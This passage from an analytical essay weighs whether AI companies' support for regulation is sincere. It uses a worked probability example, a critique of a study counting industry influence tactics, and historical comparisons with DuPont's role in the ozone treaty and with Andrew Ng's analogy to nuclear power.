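General support raises the probability that a company is sincere only from 50 to 60 per cent, because most strategic companies offer it too. Support for the costly law then raises the probability to about 94 per cent, because strategic companies would rarely support that law. A company that declines to support it could easily still be sincere, since half of sincere companies also decline.

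Economists call statements that are free to make and bind nobody "cheap talk". *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) says such statements can still be informative when the speaker and listener want similar enough things. *Undermining Mental Proof* (2024) explains that when interests conflict, people need a signal that is hard to fake. The costly law in the example is such a signal.

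#### What would break the example

The two kinds of support are unlikely to be independent, because a company that backs a specific AI law will nearly always say it supports regulation in general. If every company that backs the costly law also says this, then 50 sincere companies and 5 strategic ones give both kinds of support, and the probability that a company giving both is sincere is 91 per cent. The probability would be the same if we knew only that the company backed the costly law, so the general statement adds no evidence of sincerity.

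The mistake grows when people count several laws. If a company backed a second costly law and the two decisions were independent, the probability would rise from 94 to over 99 per cent. But a strategic company that backed one law to build a reputation for safety would probably back the next for the same reason, so five endorsements may be hardly better evidence than one.

Whether the law is costly to the company matters even more. If it mainly hurts rivals, or requires what the company already does, half the strategic companies might support it too. Support would then be no evidence of sincerity, and the probability would stay at 60 per cent. The same problem arises if a company endorses a bill in public while its lobbyists ask for weaker terms, which is why Anthropic's leaked draft bill damaged its credibility.

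The answer also depends on what people believed before seeing the evidence. A critic who thinks only one AI company in ten is sincere would put the chance that this one is sincere at about 63 per cent after seeing both kinds of support, not 94. The critic and an admirer of the company could therefore read the same evidence correctly and still disagree. Real companies also have mixed motives, and their executives, researchers and lobbyists may want different things.

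Nobody knows the true percentages for AI developers or any other industry. To estimate them, a researcher would have to list companies that supported laws on their own products, including forgotten ones, and find out how each behaved afterwards.

### A count of tactics in the news

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, presented in June 2026, Birhane, Angius and five colleagues tried to measure the AI industry's conduct more systematically. They described 27 mechanisms companies can use to influence regulation, from lobbying and political donations to hiring former officials, and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common types were attempts to shape public debate and what they call "elusion of law", such as ignoring or misreading privacy and copyright rules.

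The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* announced that AI companies use techniques similar to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. The paper is weak evidence for this, because Birhane and colleagues drew on studies of those industries to build their list of mechanisms. They also did not look for these mechanisms in news about airlines, hospitals or trade unions. Many of these also lobby and hire former officials, so the count cannot show that AI companies do it unusually often.

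The choice of articles affected how common lobbying appeared to be. Birhane and colleagues drew 25 articles at random from 100 that experts had gathered because they concerned regulation and industry influence. They also sampled 75 Reuters reports from around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the negotiations over the European Union's AI Act. To find these, they started with 24,629 search results, kept Reuters reports with words such as "musk" or "antitrust" in the title, and narrowed those to 181 by hand before sampling. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the experts' articles but only 3 per cent of the Reuters reports.

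Two researchers read every article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, had at least one in common for another 44, and had none in common for the remaining 35. They then discussed their differences and left out any instance they could not agree on. Some disagreement was inevitable with so many categories, but this much suggests that the results depend heavily on who reads the articles. One category, "ethics washing", covers companies that pose as guardians of safety without taking meaningful action. People who disagree about Anthropic's sincerity would probably disagree about whether its announcements belong there.

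Birhane and colleagues did not measure whether any of these tactics worked. They write that their results "do not speak to potential correlations or causal effects" between the mechanisms and what regulators did. The study therefore cannot establish regulatory capture, yet they urge governments to treat capture as an emergency. That goes well beyond what a count of news reports can support. Their list of mechanisms would be more useful if someone applied it to several industries and then checked what happened to the laws governing them.

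### Choosing industries because they behaved badly

Critics cite tobacco and opioid companies because those companies behaved badly. Examples chosen this way show what companies can do, but they are a poor guide to how often companies do it.

Guest supports her case against the AI industry with *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, a European Environment Agency collection of cases in which people ignored signs of danger. For its 2013 volume, two researchers also examined 88 alleged false alarms and judged that only four were actually false. This is a reason to take warnings seriously, but it is little evidence of how honest companies usually are. To judge that, it helps to look at a company whose support for regulation turned out well.

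#### DuPont and the ozone layer

The American chemical company DuPont was the largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, proposed that CFCs destroy the ozone that protects the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. According to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), DuPont's response looked a lot like the tobacco industry's. DuPont and other companies paid for academic research, asked the government to wait two or three years for the results, and warned that CFCs supported 200,000 American jobs. DuPont also promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat. In 1980 it helped set up a trade association to resist further limits.

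British scientists discovered the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985. In September 1986 DuPont said there was still no immediate hazard, but that it would be "prudent to limit" worldwide emissions, and it supported a United Nations agreement to do so. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol a year later. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) credits the treaty with halting 99 per cent of global production of the chemicals it covers.

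DuPont had good commercial reasons to change sides and join environmentalists in what Maxwell and Briscoe call a coalition of "the green and the greedy". CFCs had become barely profitable, and the company expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. Only a few large companies could make the substitutes, and customers would not pay the higher price unless governments restricted CFCs.

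DuPont became a reliable ally only gradually. In March 1988 its chairman refused a request from three senators to stop making CFCs. A scientific panel then reported ozone losses over the Northern Hemisphere. NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest* records that DuPont announced a phase-out three weeks after the refusal. The Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat* noted that the announcement gave no timetable. In January 1990 DuPont testified that ending production by mid-1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project. A year later its executives were urging the government to move faster.

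DuPont's case shows that a company can pay for research, ask for delay and warn about jobs without causing a tobacco-style outcome, and can later help produce an excellent law while acting in its own interest. Congress also set some terms of its own. In 1990 it taxed the extra profits that companies made from scarce CFCs and limited some of the substitutes DuPont wanted to sell. Greenpeace's *Du Pont* still argued that the treaty protected the industry's profits by allowing developing countries to use the old chemicals for years longer.

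AI developers have less reason to welcome strict limits than DuPont had. CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business and it had replacements to sell, while OpenAI and Anthropic depend on the models those limits would cover. DuPont's history also shows the risk of judging companies by their character. While it was winning praise for protecting the ozone layer, it was not disclosing the risks of PFOA, a chemical it used to make Teflon. In 2005 it agreed to pay $16.5 million to settle a federal complaint that it had failed to report what it knew.

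#### Andrew Ng and the fear of nuclear power

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who invests in AI companies, compares large AI companies to oil companies and reaches the opposite conclusion from the tobacco comparison. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, he argues that oil companies spent years stirring up fear of nuclear power. He thinks the resulting restrictions caused millions of early deaths because countries burned more polluting fuels instead. Like LeCun, Ng thinks large AI companies are exaggerating danger in the same way, to block open-source competitors. He supports federal preemption of state laws that limit AI development.

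Ng's comparison with the oil companies needs the same tests as the comparison with tobacco. Fear made nuclear plants harder to build, but so did high construction costs, slower growth in electricity demand, and the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. It is hard to say how much the oil companies contributed. They were also attacking a competitor's product, whereas AI developers mostly warn about their own. The comparison therefore fits the dispute over open models much better than it fits warnings about AI in general.

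The tobacco comparison hides a harm that restricting AI could cause. If governments had restricted cigarettes too harshly in 1954, smokers would have lost a pleasure and companies would have lost money, but few people would have died as a result. Restricting a useful technology can lead to deaths, as Ng believes happened with nuclear power. A government that delayed a dangerous AI model might prevent a disaster, but it might also delay a medicine that the model would have helped to discover.
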